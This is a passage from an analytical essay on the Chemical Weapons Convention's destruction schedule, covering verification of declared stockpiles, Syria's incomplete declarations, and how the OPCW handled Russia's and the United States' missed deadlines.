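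Russia still could not accept the draft in August, but its objections were about money. It estimated that it would have to pay 450 million dollars for inspections of its storage sites, destruction plants and former production plants, and it assured the committee that its proposed changes did not affect security. It did not ask for more time to destroy its weapons, which also suggests the June draft had already given it most of what it needed on the schedule.

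### Whether the schedule levels anything out

The US commentary takes levelling out to mean that states with larger stockpiles must destroy more each year than states with smaller ones, so that all of them finish together by the end of year ten. The Convention's adopted percentages require this. By the end of year five, the 40,000-ton state must destroy at least 8,000 tons and the 1,000-ton state at least 200.

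This reading excludes very little. If all states must reach zero by the same date, a larger holder has to destroy more tons under any schedule. Even a treaty that let all states keep everything until year nine and then destroy it in a single year would qualify. The reading does rule out a schedule in which every state destroys the same number of tons each year, because small holders would then finish years before large ones, as France feared in the 1980s. But the common final deadline and the percentages already rule out such a schedule.

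The January draft is strong evidence that negotiators originally meant more by the levelling-out principle. In that draft, the principle introduced a rule that would have brought every large holder down to 500 tonnes while all of them still had weapons. The US commentary described the final treaty, and its reading suited the United States, which as the second-largest holder would have had to do more under the older meaning.

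The Executive Council has to check each general plan against paragraphs 15 to 19, including the sentence on levelling out in paragraph 15. But that sentence gives no level, date or method of calculation, while paragraph 17 gives exact percentages. Any plan that follows the minimum percentages will leave stockpiles unequal, so a small state that used paragraph 15 to demand more from a large neighbour would find it hard to argue that this inequality breaks the order of destruction.

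The schedule narrows the gap between the two imaginary states' stockpiles from 39,000 tons to 21,450 by the end of year seven and removes it only at the end, so it does not level out the stockpiles in the ordinary sense of the words. A government worried about the total amount of gas near its borders gains something from the reductions along the way, but one that relied on having a chemical arsenal comparable to its neighbour's does not benefit until both arsenals are gone.

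### Production plants

The equal-level idea lasted longer in the rules for the plants that had made the weapons. In the OPCW's text of the Convention, Part V of the Verification Annex sets a separate order of destruction for these plants, and that order closely follows the one in the Conference on Disarmament's January draft.

States must destroy plants that produced Schedule 1 chemicals within ten years. For original members, destruction is divided into three periods, covering years two to five, six to eight, and nine and ten. The unit is annual production capacity in agent tonnes, meaning the amount a plant could make in a year according to test runs or, if there were none, its design. States are to agree on "appropriate" levels for the end of year eight. Each state destroys its capacity above the agreed level in equal steps over the first two periods, and the rest in the third. States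 must destroy other production plants by the end of year five.

To illustrate levelling out in the older sense, suppose one state could make 3,000 tons a year, another could make 300, and the agreed level for both is 200. If each destroys half of its excess in each of the first two periods, the larger state removes 1,400 tons of capacity by the end of year five and another 1,400 by the end of year eight, while the smaller state removes 50 tons in each period. Both then have 200 tons of capacity left, which they destroy in years nine and ten.

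But the draft didn't require the level to be the same for every state. If states agreed on 20 per cent of each country's original capacity, the two would have 600 and 60 tons left at the end of year eight, and the larger would still have ten times as much as the smaller. The negotiators had written a formula and left the key number for later, as West Germany and Italy had in 1988.

Two further rules stop a state from keeping a usable production line while it reduces its capacity on paper. When it destroys capacity at a Schedule 1 plant, it must also destroy any chemical weapons plant that supplied that plant or filled munitions with its product. And if the state temporarily converts a production plant to destroy weapons, the plant still counts towards the capacity it must eliminate.

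Levelling out matters less for production plants than for stockpiles. The January draft required states to make their plants inoperable within three months of the Convention taking effect, so the capacity left in year eight would be in plants that were already shut down. A neighbour would still have to worry about how quickly someone could restart them, but that is a smaller danger than thousands of tons of nerve agent ready for use. This may be why the provision for agreed levels survived when the ceiling on stockpiles did not. Russia told the committee that the rules on plant equipment would cost it 10 billion roubles a year, plus 50 billion for reconstruction. The Convention eventually allowed states to convert some plants permanently to civilian use, but only in exceptional cases and with the approval of the Conference of the States Parties.

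### States that join late

The January draft required the destruction periods for production plants to be adapted for states that joined after the Convention took effect. The rules on stockpiles make no such adjustment. They count the starting date for destruction from the day a state joins but the deadlines for the percentages from April 1997, so the two can conflict.

A state that joins at the end of year six with 1,000 tons of Category 1 weapons has two years to begin destroying them, but must have destroyed 450 tons by the end of year seven. The deadline for destroying any phosgene or empty shells passed a year before it joined. The 120-day period for proposing lower percentages ended in 1997. The state can still ask for an extension. Without one, it is likely to miss the year-seven deadline, and if it has any phosgene or empty shells, it is in breach on the day it joins.

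The treaty has a separate rule for a state that joins after year ten. In both the June draft and the final version, such a state must destroy its weapons as soon as possible, and the Executive Council decides the order of destruction and the procedures for stringent verification. Syria came under this rule when it joined in 2013.

The rule also produces an odd result around the tenth anniversary. A state that joined a year before the anniversary with 1,000 tons would have had twelve months to destroy them all, unless it obtained an extension. If it had joined just over a year later, the Council would have written a schedule for its particular stockpile. That schedule might have been stricter than the percentages, but the Council could have set dates that the state was able to meet.

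The late-joiner rule partly addresses Morel's 1988 warning that a state could stay outside, keep its weapons and join near the end. Such a state can't claim a new ten-year period for destruction, and the Council can order it to destroy its weapons quickly. But its neighbours may already have destroyed all of theirs, leaving no stockpiles to level with the newcomer's. In that case, the Council can help them only by shortening the time during which the newcomer is the only one with chemical weapons.

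## Checking declared stockpiles and finding undeclared ones

A government can end up as the only one in its region with chemical weapons by staying outside the Convention, or by joining, declaring most of its stockpile and hiding the rest. Every percentage in the order of destruction is a percentage of the declared baseline, so the schedule doesn't cover the hidden part.

Suppose a state declares D tons, hides H tons and has destroyed a fraction p of what it declared. The quantity it really has left is:

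R = (1 − p)D + H

The declared stockpile falls to zero on schedule, while the undeclared one stays the same size. Suppose the state in the earlier examples, which declared 40,000 tons, has another 1,000 tons that it never declared. The hidden tons make up 2.4 per cent of its arsenal at the start and 4.3 per cent at the end of year seven, if it has destroyed the required 45 per cent of its declared stockpile. At the end of year ten, they are its whole arsenal, while a neighbour that declared all of its own 1,000 tons has nothing left. A hidden stock that hardly mattered at the start therefore becomes more valuable the more closely other states keep to the schedule.

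### What the superpowers told each other

The United States and the Soviet Union began exchanging figures before the convention existed. On 23 September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Shevardnadze and the US secretary of state, James Baker, signed a memorandum on a data exchange and a "verification experiment". Its text appears in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (1990).

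In Phase I, each side had to declare its total stockpile in agent tons, the amount at each storage site, the name of every chemical it held, and the shares it kept in munitions and in storage containers. It also had to give the exact locations of its storage sites and its production and destruction plants. Each could temporarily withhold some storage locations for security reasons, apparently as long as these held no more than 2 per cent of its stockpile. The two governments exchanged data on 29 December 1989, two days before the deadline.

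The memorandum also provided for visits, to begin by the end of June 1990 if the two sides had agreed on the arrangements. Each side would show the other some of its storage sites and production plants, along with two industrial chemical plants. The host chose which ones, so although visitors could learn a good deal about how it stored its shells, they could not tell whether it had listed them all.

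Phase II was much more demanding. Each side would hand over a detailed inventory of every storage site, the capacity of every production plant, its preliminary plans for destruction, and the location of any laboratory or test site it had used to develop chemical weapons since 1946. They would exchange this information at least four months before initialling the multilateral convention. During those months, each could inspect up to five declared sites of its choice. It could also make up to five challenge inspections, at places the other side might not have declared. Another five could follow while the two legislatures considered the signed treaty.

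Only the challenge inspections could have found a hidden stock. Ten inspections at random sites would have been unlikely to find one in a country the size of the Soviet Union, but a government with satellite photographs or a well-placed defector would have had better leads. The 1990 agreement added trial challenge inspections at undeclared facilities and gave the two governments six months to agree on where and how to hold them.

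### Forty thousand tons or seventy-five thousand

The first exchange of data left the size of the Soviet stockpile uncertain. In June 1990 the Los Angeles Times reported that Soviet officials had apparently told the US government they had about 40,000 tons, while the Pentagon had estimated 75,000. American inspectors could measure how much the Soviet Union destroyed, but they would have to rely on its declaration for the starting quantity.

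If the Pentagon was right, the Soviet Union had 35,000 undeclared tons. The table shows how the real stockpile would have changed as the declared one shrank.

| Stage | Declared tons left | Actual tons left | Undeclared share of the actual stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40,000 | 75,000 | 47% |
| Half of the baseline destroyed | 20,000 | 55,000 | 64% |
| Common ceiling of the 1990 agreement | 5,000 | 40,000 | 88% |
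| Lower ceiling under a global convention | 500 | 35,500 | 99% |
| Declared stockpile destroyed | 0 | 35,000 | 100% |

At the 5,000-ton ceiling, the Soviet Union would have truthfully reported destroying 35,000 tons. It would still have had 40,000 tons, as much as it had declared at the start and eight times as much as the United States. American inspectors at the destruction plants could have done their jobs perfectly without noticing anything wrong.

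The Pentagon's figure was an estimate, and other American agencies disputed it. The newspaper does not specify whether the figure covered only the chemicals or also the shells and containers. Including them would account for some of the difference. The Pentagon also had an interest in a large Soviet total because it had wanted new binary weapons. The dispute was hard to resolve because even an honest Soviet government that showed inspectors 40,000 tons could not have proved that another 35,000 did not exist.

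### What inspectors can confirm

The Convention requires a declaration about as detailed as the one in Phase II. The OPCW's text requires a possessor state to give the coordinates and a site diagram of each storage facility, along with an inventory of the weapons there. The state must also declare any transfer or receipt of chemical weapons since 1 January 1946 that exceeded one tonne of a chemical in a year, and name the other country. These declarations can be compared, so if one state declares that it sent 50 tons of mustard to another and the second doesn't mention them, the discrepancy has to be explained. For transfers before 1970, however, states need only supply whatever information they still have.

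A declaration by itself shows only what a government is willing to acknowledge. Inspectors visit the storage sites promptly afterwards to check the inventory. They put seals on the stocks during the count so they can tell if anyone removes weapons before it is finished. If the stocks match the declaration, the inspectors have confirmed the contents of the listed bunkers but learned little about any others.

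Inspectors sample munitions to check what is inside them. Without sampling, a state could declare shells full of water, destroy them to meet its percentages and keep its chemical shells elsewhere. Inspectors may choose any munition for sampling and attach a tag that will show attempted tampering. They can wait to take the sample until it is practical, but must take it by the end of destruction operations.

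The Technical Secretariat keeps inspecting a storage site until it is empty. It normally gives 48 hours' notice but varies the timing of inspections so that the host can't predict them, and instruments monitor the site between visits. Together, these measures make it difficult to remove weapons from a declared site unnoticed.

Inspectors have the best evidence at the destruction plants. They may enter a plant at least 60 days before it starts up, to supervise the installation of their equipment and test it. The host must notify them at least four hours before each shipment leaves a storage site, and they check the shipment when it arrives. They have access throughout the active phase of destruction, and can verify what goes in, how the process runs, what comes out and whether workers have mutilated the metal parts. By the end, they can be very confident that a particular quantity of sarin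 no longer exists, but they can't count any weapons that the host doesn't bring to the plant.

After each period of destruction, the Secretariat confirms the state's report that it has destroyed the designated quantity. It also confirms when a storage site is empty. Certification at the end of a programme therefore covers only what the state declared. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) celebrated the destruction of all declared stockpiles, completed that July. Less than three years later, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in Syria.

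The Convention allows challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites. In a 1993 paper for the chemical industry, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained that any member could request one at any facility, government or private, that it suspected of breaking the treaty. The facility could protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering sensitive equipment. The agency warned that a chemical weapons plant generally looks like an ordinary chemical plant from the outside, and that a state could build one with commercial equipment.

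A challenge inspection can confirm a suspicion about a particular site, and the possibility of one may discourage a government from hiding weapons where others might look. But whoever requests the inspection has to know which site to name. If the inspectors find nothing, they have cleared only that site, and the government may have moved weapons out before they arrived.

### Syria's accelerated schedule

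In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Syria joined the Convention on 14 September. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, it did so under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid threatened American airstrikes.

Syria joined the Convention late and needed its own schedule. The Executive Council adopted one on 27 September 2013, more than two weeks before the Convention took effect for Syria, and the UN Security Council backed it the same day with resolution 2118. Syria had to eliminate its entire programme by the middle of 2014, which gave it about nine months. The Executive Council added detailed requirements in November. The urgent task was to remove the chemicals from a country in civil war, and the balance between Syria's arsenal and those of other states had little influence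 on the schedule.

A country at war could not build and run destruction plants on that timetable, so in the first half of 2014 ships carried the declared chemicals away from the port of Latakia, and other countries took on their destruction. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time, recalled that both his organisation and the UN wanted to lead the operation. Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, proposed a joint mission under a coordinator who reported to both. More than thirty countries and the European Union paid into a trust fund for it, and many also provided help in kind. This departed greatly from the Convention's usual rule that possessor states pay for their own disarmament.

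The effort to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons programme succeeded when judged against what Syria had declared. According to the May 2026 issue of the OPCW's monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), members had destroyed all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014, and the Secretariat had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

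### The gaps in Syria's declaration

The Secretariat never managed to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. From 2014 it raised 26 issues with the Syrian government, some involving potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions, and had resolved only seven by May 2026.

The use of chemical weapons also continued. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) lists a government attack with sarin on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and the use of chlorine in Douma in 2018. The sarin attack took place about three years after the declared chemicals had left Syria, so the government must have kept some sarin or the means to make it, or else started again. The chlorine attack is weaker evidence of undeclared weapons, because chlorine is a common industrial chemical and using it as a weapon does not require a hidden stockpile.

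In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open questions. Syria took none of the required steps. By then the inspectors had known for years that Syria's earlier declaration was unreliable, but they still had not found the missing weapons.

This changed after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities agreed to help, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the Secretariat had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the weapons programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 places and interviewed former members of the programme. Syrian officials had handed over boxes of documents, three of which together held more than 7,500 pages. Samples from buried, decayed barrels tested positive for one chemical warfare agent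 and later for a second.

Even with a cooperative government, inspectors could arrive too late. The February 2026 issue of the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* describes a visit to a site near Aleppo. In August 2025, former Syrian experts had told the Secretariat that 75 undeclared cylinders there might count as chemical weapons. Security conditions delayed the visit until late January. When the team arrived, the cylinders were gone, and someone had emptied more than a dozen large containers for chemical ingredients. Syrian officials said that the cylinders had left the site on 24 December and had reportedly ended up at a local scrapyard. The team saw pieces there that might have come from gas cylinders. Syria opened an investigation, but if the scrapyard account is true, nobody will be able to establish exactly what the cylinders contained.

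The OPCW's staff left Syria on 17 March 2026 because security in the region was worsening. They resumed deployments that spring, and in May a team searched several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in the centre of the country. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the same type as those used in the Ghouta attack.

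### What Syria has destroyed since

Syria amended its declaration in June. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council on 3 September that Syria had added another production facility, a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty chemical munitions and two storage sites for the finds (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In July the Executive Council approved a plan for verifying destruction and restored the rights in the organisation that Syria had lost in 2021.

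In August inspectors checked the new inventories and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, which put them in Category 3. On 24 November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a team had identified more suspected equipment early that month (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). By 26 November Syria had also announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, the state news agency reported (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

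These quantities are small by the standards of the two superpowers, and forty-two empty bombs are far below the 1,000 tons that France considered militarily significant in the 1980s. But France was thinking of armies with gas masks, and the Ghouta attack showed that a government can kill many civilians with a few rockets. The newly declared ingredient for nerve agents is also more worrying than the bomb casings. As of September, the same 19 issues were still open.

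The gaps in Syria's declaration may never all be closed. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration, and blamed Israeli airstrikes, among other things. Israel said after Assad's fall that it had bombed remaining chemical weapons capabilities to keep them from radicals. The strikes may have destroyed weapons faster than any OPCW plan would have, but inspectors can't count what was in a bombed building.

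Russia welcomed the new government's cooperation, but its delegate told the Security Council that the Secretariat had dragged out the Syrian case for over ten years to put pressure on Damascus. He also said there was no clear proof that the finds belonged to Assad's government, since armed groups had held much of the country and some had used toxic chemicals. His argument about armed groups is a fair reason to examine each site carefully, but it does little to explain the aerial bombs, which are of little use to a group without aircraft. The May discovery also makes it much harder to argue that the Secretariat had invented its doubts about the declaration.

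Political change, however, made the discovery possible. The inspectors had the right to ask questions throughout, and their questions turned out to be good ones. After December 2024, they also had a government willing to let them into the right buildings and former weapons experts who were free to tell them where to look.

### The dispute over Russian nerve agents

In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile under OPCW verification, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Britain held the Russian state responsible, and Britain and the United States accused Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme. Russia denies the poisoning and maintains that it has destroyed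 all its chemical weapons.

Even if the accusation is true, it does not show that the Pentagon's old estimate of 75,000 tons was right. A poisoner needs only a tiny quantity, which a laboratory could make at any time without a stockpile. The Convention also lets each member make up to a ton of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for defensive or peaceful purposes, so small quantities are not always illegal. An order of destruction measured in tons could not reveal such a small quantity, and inspectors carrying out a challenge inspection would have to find the right laboratory in the largest country in the world.

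## Handling a party that misses a deadline

A government can also keep chemical weapons openly, by declaring all of them and then destroying them more slowly than it promised. The Convention originally required all destruction to be finished by 29 April 2007. Russia finished more than ten years after that date and the United States more than sixteen, both under inspection and with the knowledge of every other member.

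### Asking for more time

Paragraphs 20 to 28 of Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex cover states that can't keep to the schedule. If the Executive Council finds that a state's general plan doesn't fit the order of destruction, it consults the state to bring the plan into line. States could propose lower percentages only until August 1997. After that, a state running late has had to ask for an extension.

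A state seeking to extend an intermediate deadline applies at least 180 days in advance, explaining the delay and showing how it will meet the next deadline. The Council makes a recommendation and the Conference of the States Parties decides. An extension moves only that deadline, so the state must still reach the full cumulative percentage by the next one, and its final deadline does not change.

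Suppose a state with 40,000 tons has destroyed nothing by the end of year three and gets an extension for its first 1 per cent. It still has to destroy 8,000 tons by the end of year five. The rule is meant to stop a state from delaying its whole programme one extension at a time, but it also requires faster destruction from a state that has already failed to meet a slower schedule.

A state that needed more time than the final deadline allowed had to apply by the end of year nine, 29 April 2006, with reasons, a proposed length and a detailed plan. The extension must be the minimum necessary and can't run past the end of year 15, 29 April 2012. The Council sets conditions, including extra verification and steps to fix what has gone wrong. During the extension, the state reports its progress at least every 90 days, and any member can ask the Council for the information.

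These paragraphs allow extensions only for Category 1 weapons and don't cover a state that still has weapons after year 15. Asada (2014), in *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recalls taking part in the last year and a half of the negotiations and hearing no discussion of a procedure for non-compliance. He suggests the negotiators may have thought the extensions already dealt with the problem.

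### Seven stockpiles and their deadlines

The table gives the record of every declared possessor except Syria, which had a schedule of its own.

| State | Declared (agent tons) | Deadlines | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | Missed the final date of April 2007 without applying for an extension | July 2007 |
| South Korea | About 2,000 together with India | Met 1% and 20%; 45% extended from April 2004 to April 2007; final date extended to December 2008 and met | July 2008 |
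| India | About 2,000 together with South Korea | Met 1%, 20% and 45%; final date extended to April 2009 and met | March 2009 |
| Russia | 40,000 | 1% extended from April 2000 to April 2002 and missed; 20% extended to April 2007; 45% extended to December 2009; final date extended to April 2012 and missed | September 2017 |
| Libya | 1,400, mostly Category 2 | Final date extended to April 2012 and missed | Category 1 by February 2014, Category 2 by January 2018 |
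| Iraq | Unknown quantity in two bombed bunkers | Joined after year ten, so the ordinary deadlines did not apply | By March 2018 |
| United States | 28,000 | Met 1% and 20%; 45% extended from April 2004 to December 2007; final date extended to April 2012 and missed | July 2023 |

The figure for India and South Korea is rough. Asada cites an estimate of about 2,000 tons each, which looks too high. Lewis (2014), in *Fact Sheet*, for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, puts the total declared by members at 71,196 tons. The other stockpiles in the table account for about 69,400 tons of that, which leaves roughly 2,000 for the two countries together. South Korea never publicly acknowledged its weapons, and official documents such as the OPCW's *Request by a State Party for an Extension* (2003) don't name it.

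None of the six states with a ten-year deadline met it. Albania came closest. In 2003, nine years after joining the Convention, it acknowledged having 16 tons of chemical weapons. Two days before the deadline, it notified the Council that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It never formally requested an extension, so Asada considers it to have been technically in violation until it finished in July. Russia and the United States still had more than 40,000 tons between them during those weeks, but both were in compliance because they had applied for extensions in time.

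Libya had destroyed about half of its small Category 1 stock and 40 per cent of its Category 2 stock when a heating unit broke down in February 2011. Then a civil war began, and UN sanctions blocked the spare part. On 28 November 2011, Libya's new government told the OPCW that it could not finish by April 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*. The next day, the Conference extended Libya's deadline to April 2012.

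### Russia's first 400 tons

Russia had to destroy 1 per cent of its Category 1 weapons, about 400 tons, by 29 April 2000, but it had no working destruction plant. Its request for more time was dated 1 November 1999, the last day permitted, 180 days before the deadline. The Council recommended approval in April. The Conference agreed in the OPCW's *Request by the Russian Federation for an Extension of Its Obligation* (2000) on 17 May, 18 days after the deadline.

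The extension ran to the end of Phase 2. *CWC Conference Meets, Extends Deadline for Russia* (Brugger, 2000) reports that this in effect merged the 1 per cent deadline with the 20 per cent deadline of April 2002. Russia, which had destroyed almost nothing, would have had to destroy 8,000 tons in two years. The Conference can't have been very confident that it would, because on the same day it asked all members who could afford it to help, citing Russia's "grave financial and economic problems" (OPCW, *International Financial Assistance to the Russian Federation*, 2000).

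Russia missed both targets. Its first plant, at Gorny in the Saratov region, opened in December 2002. Russia met the 1 per cent target in April 2003, three years late. By then it had also applied for the longest possible extension of the final deadline.

In October 2003 the Conference set Russia a new 20 per cent deadline of 29 April 2007, which had been the original deadline for destroying its whole stockpile. The OPCW's *Extension of the Intermediate and Final Deadlines for the Destruction* (2003) also extended the 45 and 100 per cent deadlines "in principle". It required only that they follow the 20 per cent deadline in that order and gave no dates for them, so Russia had only one dated target for the next three years.

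The missing dates followed in December 2006. Russia would reach 45 per cent by the end of 2009 and, under the OPCW's *Proposal by the Russian Federation on Setting a Specific Date for Completion* (2006), 100 per cent by 29 April 2012. This left 22,000 tons for the last 28 months, or about 9,400 tons a year, compared with about 3,750 tons a year between April 2007 and the end of 2009. The revised schedule was much more back-loaded than the Convention's own, which had also put most of the work at the end.

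Russia destroyed its stockpile far more slowly than required. In August 2010 its foreign ministry blamed the global financial crisis and technical difficulties for a further delay of two and a half to three years (*Russia Delays Chemical Weapons Deadline*, The Moscow Times, 2010). Russia had destroyed 49 per cent of its stockpile by the end of 2010 and 60 per cent by the end of 2011, an increase of about 4,400 tons. It missed the 2012 deadline, then missed its new target of December 2015.

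By August 2016, Russia had destroyed 94 per cent of its stockpile, and only the plant at Kizner, in Udmurtia, was still operating. Russia then committed to finishing by December 2017, which The Moscow Times' *Russia to Destroy Its Chemical Arsenal Early* (2016) described as ahead of time. That was early only compared with the latest of several plans. Russia announced on 27 September 2017 that it had finished (Patil, *Russia & Chemical Weapons Destruction*, 2017).

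Other governments had meanwhile paid for part of the work. In 2002 the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial countries that included Russia, pledged to raise up to $20 billion over ten years to secure and destroy weapons of mass destruction, including chemical weapons. In its 2006 decision, the Conference acknowledged a "substantial contribution" from abroad. It is hard to tell how much the money sped up destruction, since Russia's own finances were recovering in the same years. Under the 1990 agreement, the United States could have slowed down to Russia's pace, but it kept destroying its own weapons and helped pay for the destruction of Russia's.

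The aid carried some risk, because a state that expects help if it is late has less reason to find the money itself. Russia probably was short of money in 2000. The case for aid would have been weaker a few years later, but by then the donors had made their promises.

### The last tenth of the American stockpile

The United States started early and met the first two deadlines. In 2003 it needed an extension for the third, and the Conference gave it until the end of 2007 to reach 45 per cent.

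In April 2006 the United States asked for the maximum extension of the final date, to 29 April 2012. Asada notes that it said in the same request that it did not expect to meet that date. It added that the Council might wish to consider what to do "closer to the deadline". The Convention allowed no later date, so the United States could not request one it expected to meet. The Conference approved the extension in December and, in the OPCW's *Request by the United States of America* (2006), called for 90-day reports, annual plans and annual reports, all of which the Convention already required.

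Official forecasts were more realistic outside The Hague. By early 2008 the Pentagon expected to be destroying chemical weapons until 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008). Congress responded with a defence spending law that called for an end date of 30 December 2017. The United States missed that deadline too, even though Congress also controlled the budget.

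The United States destroyed most of its stockpile fairly quickly, with 90 per cent gone by the end of 2011. The U.S. government's *Address to the Sixteenth Conference of the States Parties* reported that six destruction plants had finished their work, including those in Alabama and Oregon that autumn, and that a seventh, in Utah, was 99.9 per cent done. The remaining tenth of the stockpile was in Colorado and Kentucky, where the plants were still under construction four and a half years after the original final deadline.

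Lewis mentions two explanations for the delay: organisational turmoil and the switch from incineration to gentler chemical methods. The switch was partly a choice. The Convention requires states to give the highest priority to people's safety and the environment when destroying weapons, and residents near the sites had strong views about incinerators. Asada doubts that this duty could excuse the missed deadline. The United States never relied on the argument in 2011, and it would not have helped Russia or Libya.

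The last tenth was also expensive. As of 2014, Lewis put the cost of destroying the first 90 per cent at $28 billion and the estimated cost of finishing at another $10.6 billion. The first 25,000 tons therefore cost about $1.1 million a ton, and the last 2,800 would cost about $3.8 million a ton. Building two new plants for a small remainder will always be expensive per ton. Still, a government concerned only with military danger might reasonably have spent the $10.6 billion on something else, so it is more notable that the United States paid.

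After the 2012 deadline passed, the United States gave September 2023 as its new completion date. It finished in July of that year.

### The decision of 2011

It was clear well in advance that the two largest holders would break a rule that began with the words "in no case". In 2008 Donald Mahley, a senior American official, distinguished a "technical violation", caused by engineering problems, from a breach of the treaty's object and purpose. An Iranian diplomat wanted members to call any missed deadline serious non-compliance. Both agreed that there was still time to wait.

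If the Council asks a state to correct a compliance problem and the state fails to do so in time, the Conference can restrict or suspend the state's rights under the Convention, as it did to Syria in 2021. The Conference can also take grave cases to the United Nations. But the Council never made such a request to Russia, the United States or Libya, and Asada reports that it did not consider these penalties a viable option. Amending the treaty to allow a later date would have invited every member to renegotiate its terms.

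On 1 December 2011 the Conference found a third way. The OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) neither extended the deadline nor declared that anybody would be in breach of it. It noted that further extensions were "not possible", and then prescribed what would happen if the three states were late:

- Each would finish "in the shortest time possible", at its own expense, and submit a detailed plan with a completion date of its own choosing.
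- Each would report to every regular session of the Council and every annual Conference, and answer questions in closed briefings.
- The Director-General would report separately, using information from the inspectors.
- Each would invite a Council delegation to see its plants and, if possible, meet members of its parliament.

The meetings with parliamentarians were a sensible addition, because parliaments approve the funding. The Director-General drew on the inspectors' information, so members didn't have to rely on a late state's account of its progress. But the decision set no penalty for missing the new completion date, and Russia missed its date.

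The Conference vote was 101 to 1, with Iran against, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011). The Council had approved the draft a week earlier by 39 to 1. The three late states voted in favour in the Council, as did Albania, India and South Korea, which had all destroyed their own weapons by then.

Iran wanted the decision to recognise non-compliance, report it to the United Nations as a threat to international peace, set a strict time limit and convene a special conference to review progress. In a speech, its ambassador called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" but did not mention Russia, which had almost six times as much left to destroy. Robert Mikulak, the American ambassador to the OPCW, had been one of the main American advocates on the destruction articles in 1992. He dismissed the speech as a "political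 rant" and denied that his country meant to keep a stockpile.

Sergey Batsanov, the former chief Soviet and Russian negotiator, thought Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme. In the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*, he described the decision as a way to put on record that the Convention's requirements were not being met, with no great desire to punish Russia and the United States.

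Iran had the better legal argument, whatever its motives, because the treaty allows no extension past year 15 and a state that still has weapons after that has not done what it promised. The majority had the better practical argument. Referring Russia and the United States to the UN Security Council would have achieved very little, since each has a veto there. Inspectors could also have lost access if the two states, which still had most of the world's declared chemical weapons, had been suspended. Asada likens the arrangement to the compliance procedures of environmental treaties, which try to get a state back on schedule without accusing it of wrongdoing. This works for a state that wants to comply and can't, but it would do little about a state that no longer wanted to comply.

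The delays still left inspectors less time to check that nobody was producing new chemical weapons. In late 2007 they could spend only 20 per cent of their time on the chemical industry, because watching stockpiles and destruction plants took up most of the rest.

### What the small holders had left

The extensions produced the situation that the order of destruction was supposed to prevent. By November 2007, six states had destroyed about a third of the 70,000 tons they had declared, leaving about 47,000 tons. The four smaller stockpiles had never totalled more than about 3,400 tons, so Russia and the United States held at least 43,000 of the remaining tons.

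At the original final deadline in April 2007, Russia's revised schedule allowed it to hold 80 per cent of its stockpile, or 32,000 tonnes, while South Korea's extension required it to be down to 55 per cent. When India finished in March 2009, Russia could still lawfully hold up to 32,000 tonnes because its deadline for destroying 45 per cent was nine months away. The ceiling that negotiators dropped in 1992 would have limited Russia and the United States to 500 tonnes each by April 2005.

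The OPCW's figures for the end of 2011, four months before the 2012 limit, give the following picture. The tonnages are approximate.

| Holder | Share of Category 1 stockpile left | Tons left |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 40% | 16,000 |
| United States | 10% | 2,800 |
| Libya | 46% | 12 |
| Albania, India and South Korea | 0% | 0 |

Libya also had more than 800 tons of Category 2 chemicals. Fifteen years after the Convention took effect, only Russia and the United States, the largest holders from the beginning, were still above the French threshold of 1,000 tons. Their stockpiles had become less equal because the American one had shrunk much faster. Russia had about 1.4 times as much as the United States in 1997 and almost six times as much at the end of 2011.

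### Whether anyone slowed down in response

The negotiators of the 1980s would have expected such a gap to cause trouble, especially France, which had planned for stages that no state could enter alone. A state with a small stockpile might have suspended destruction until Russia caught up, or the United States might have stopped at 10,000 tons and waited.

There is no sign that any state held back its own destruction because another was late. India and South Korea were each late by a year or two, but they finished destroying their stockpiles while Russia still had most of its weapons, and both then voted for leniency. The United States was well ahead of Russia for most of the period and kept destroying its weapons. Russia overtook it in the last years, destroying its remaining weapons while the American plants in Colorado and Kentucky were unfinished or just starting up. No state left the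 Convention over the delays, and membership rose from 183 states in early 2008 to 189 in early 2014. Even Iran, which complained the most strongly, stayed, and the Conference that outvoted it also elected it to the Executive Council.

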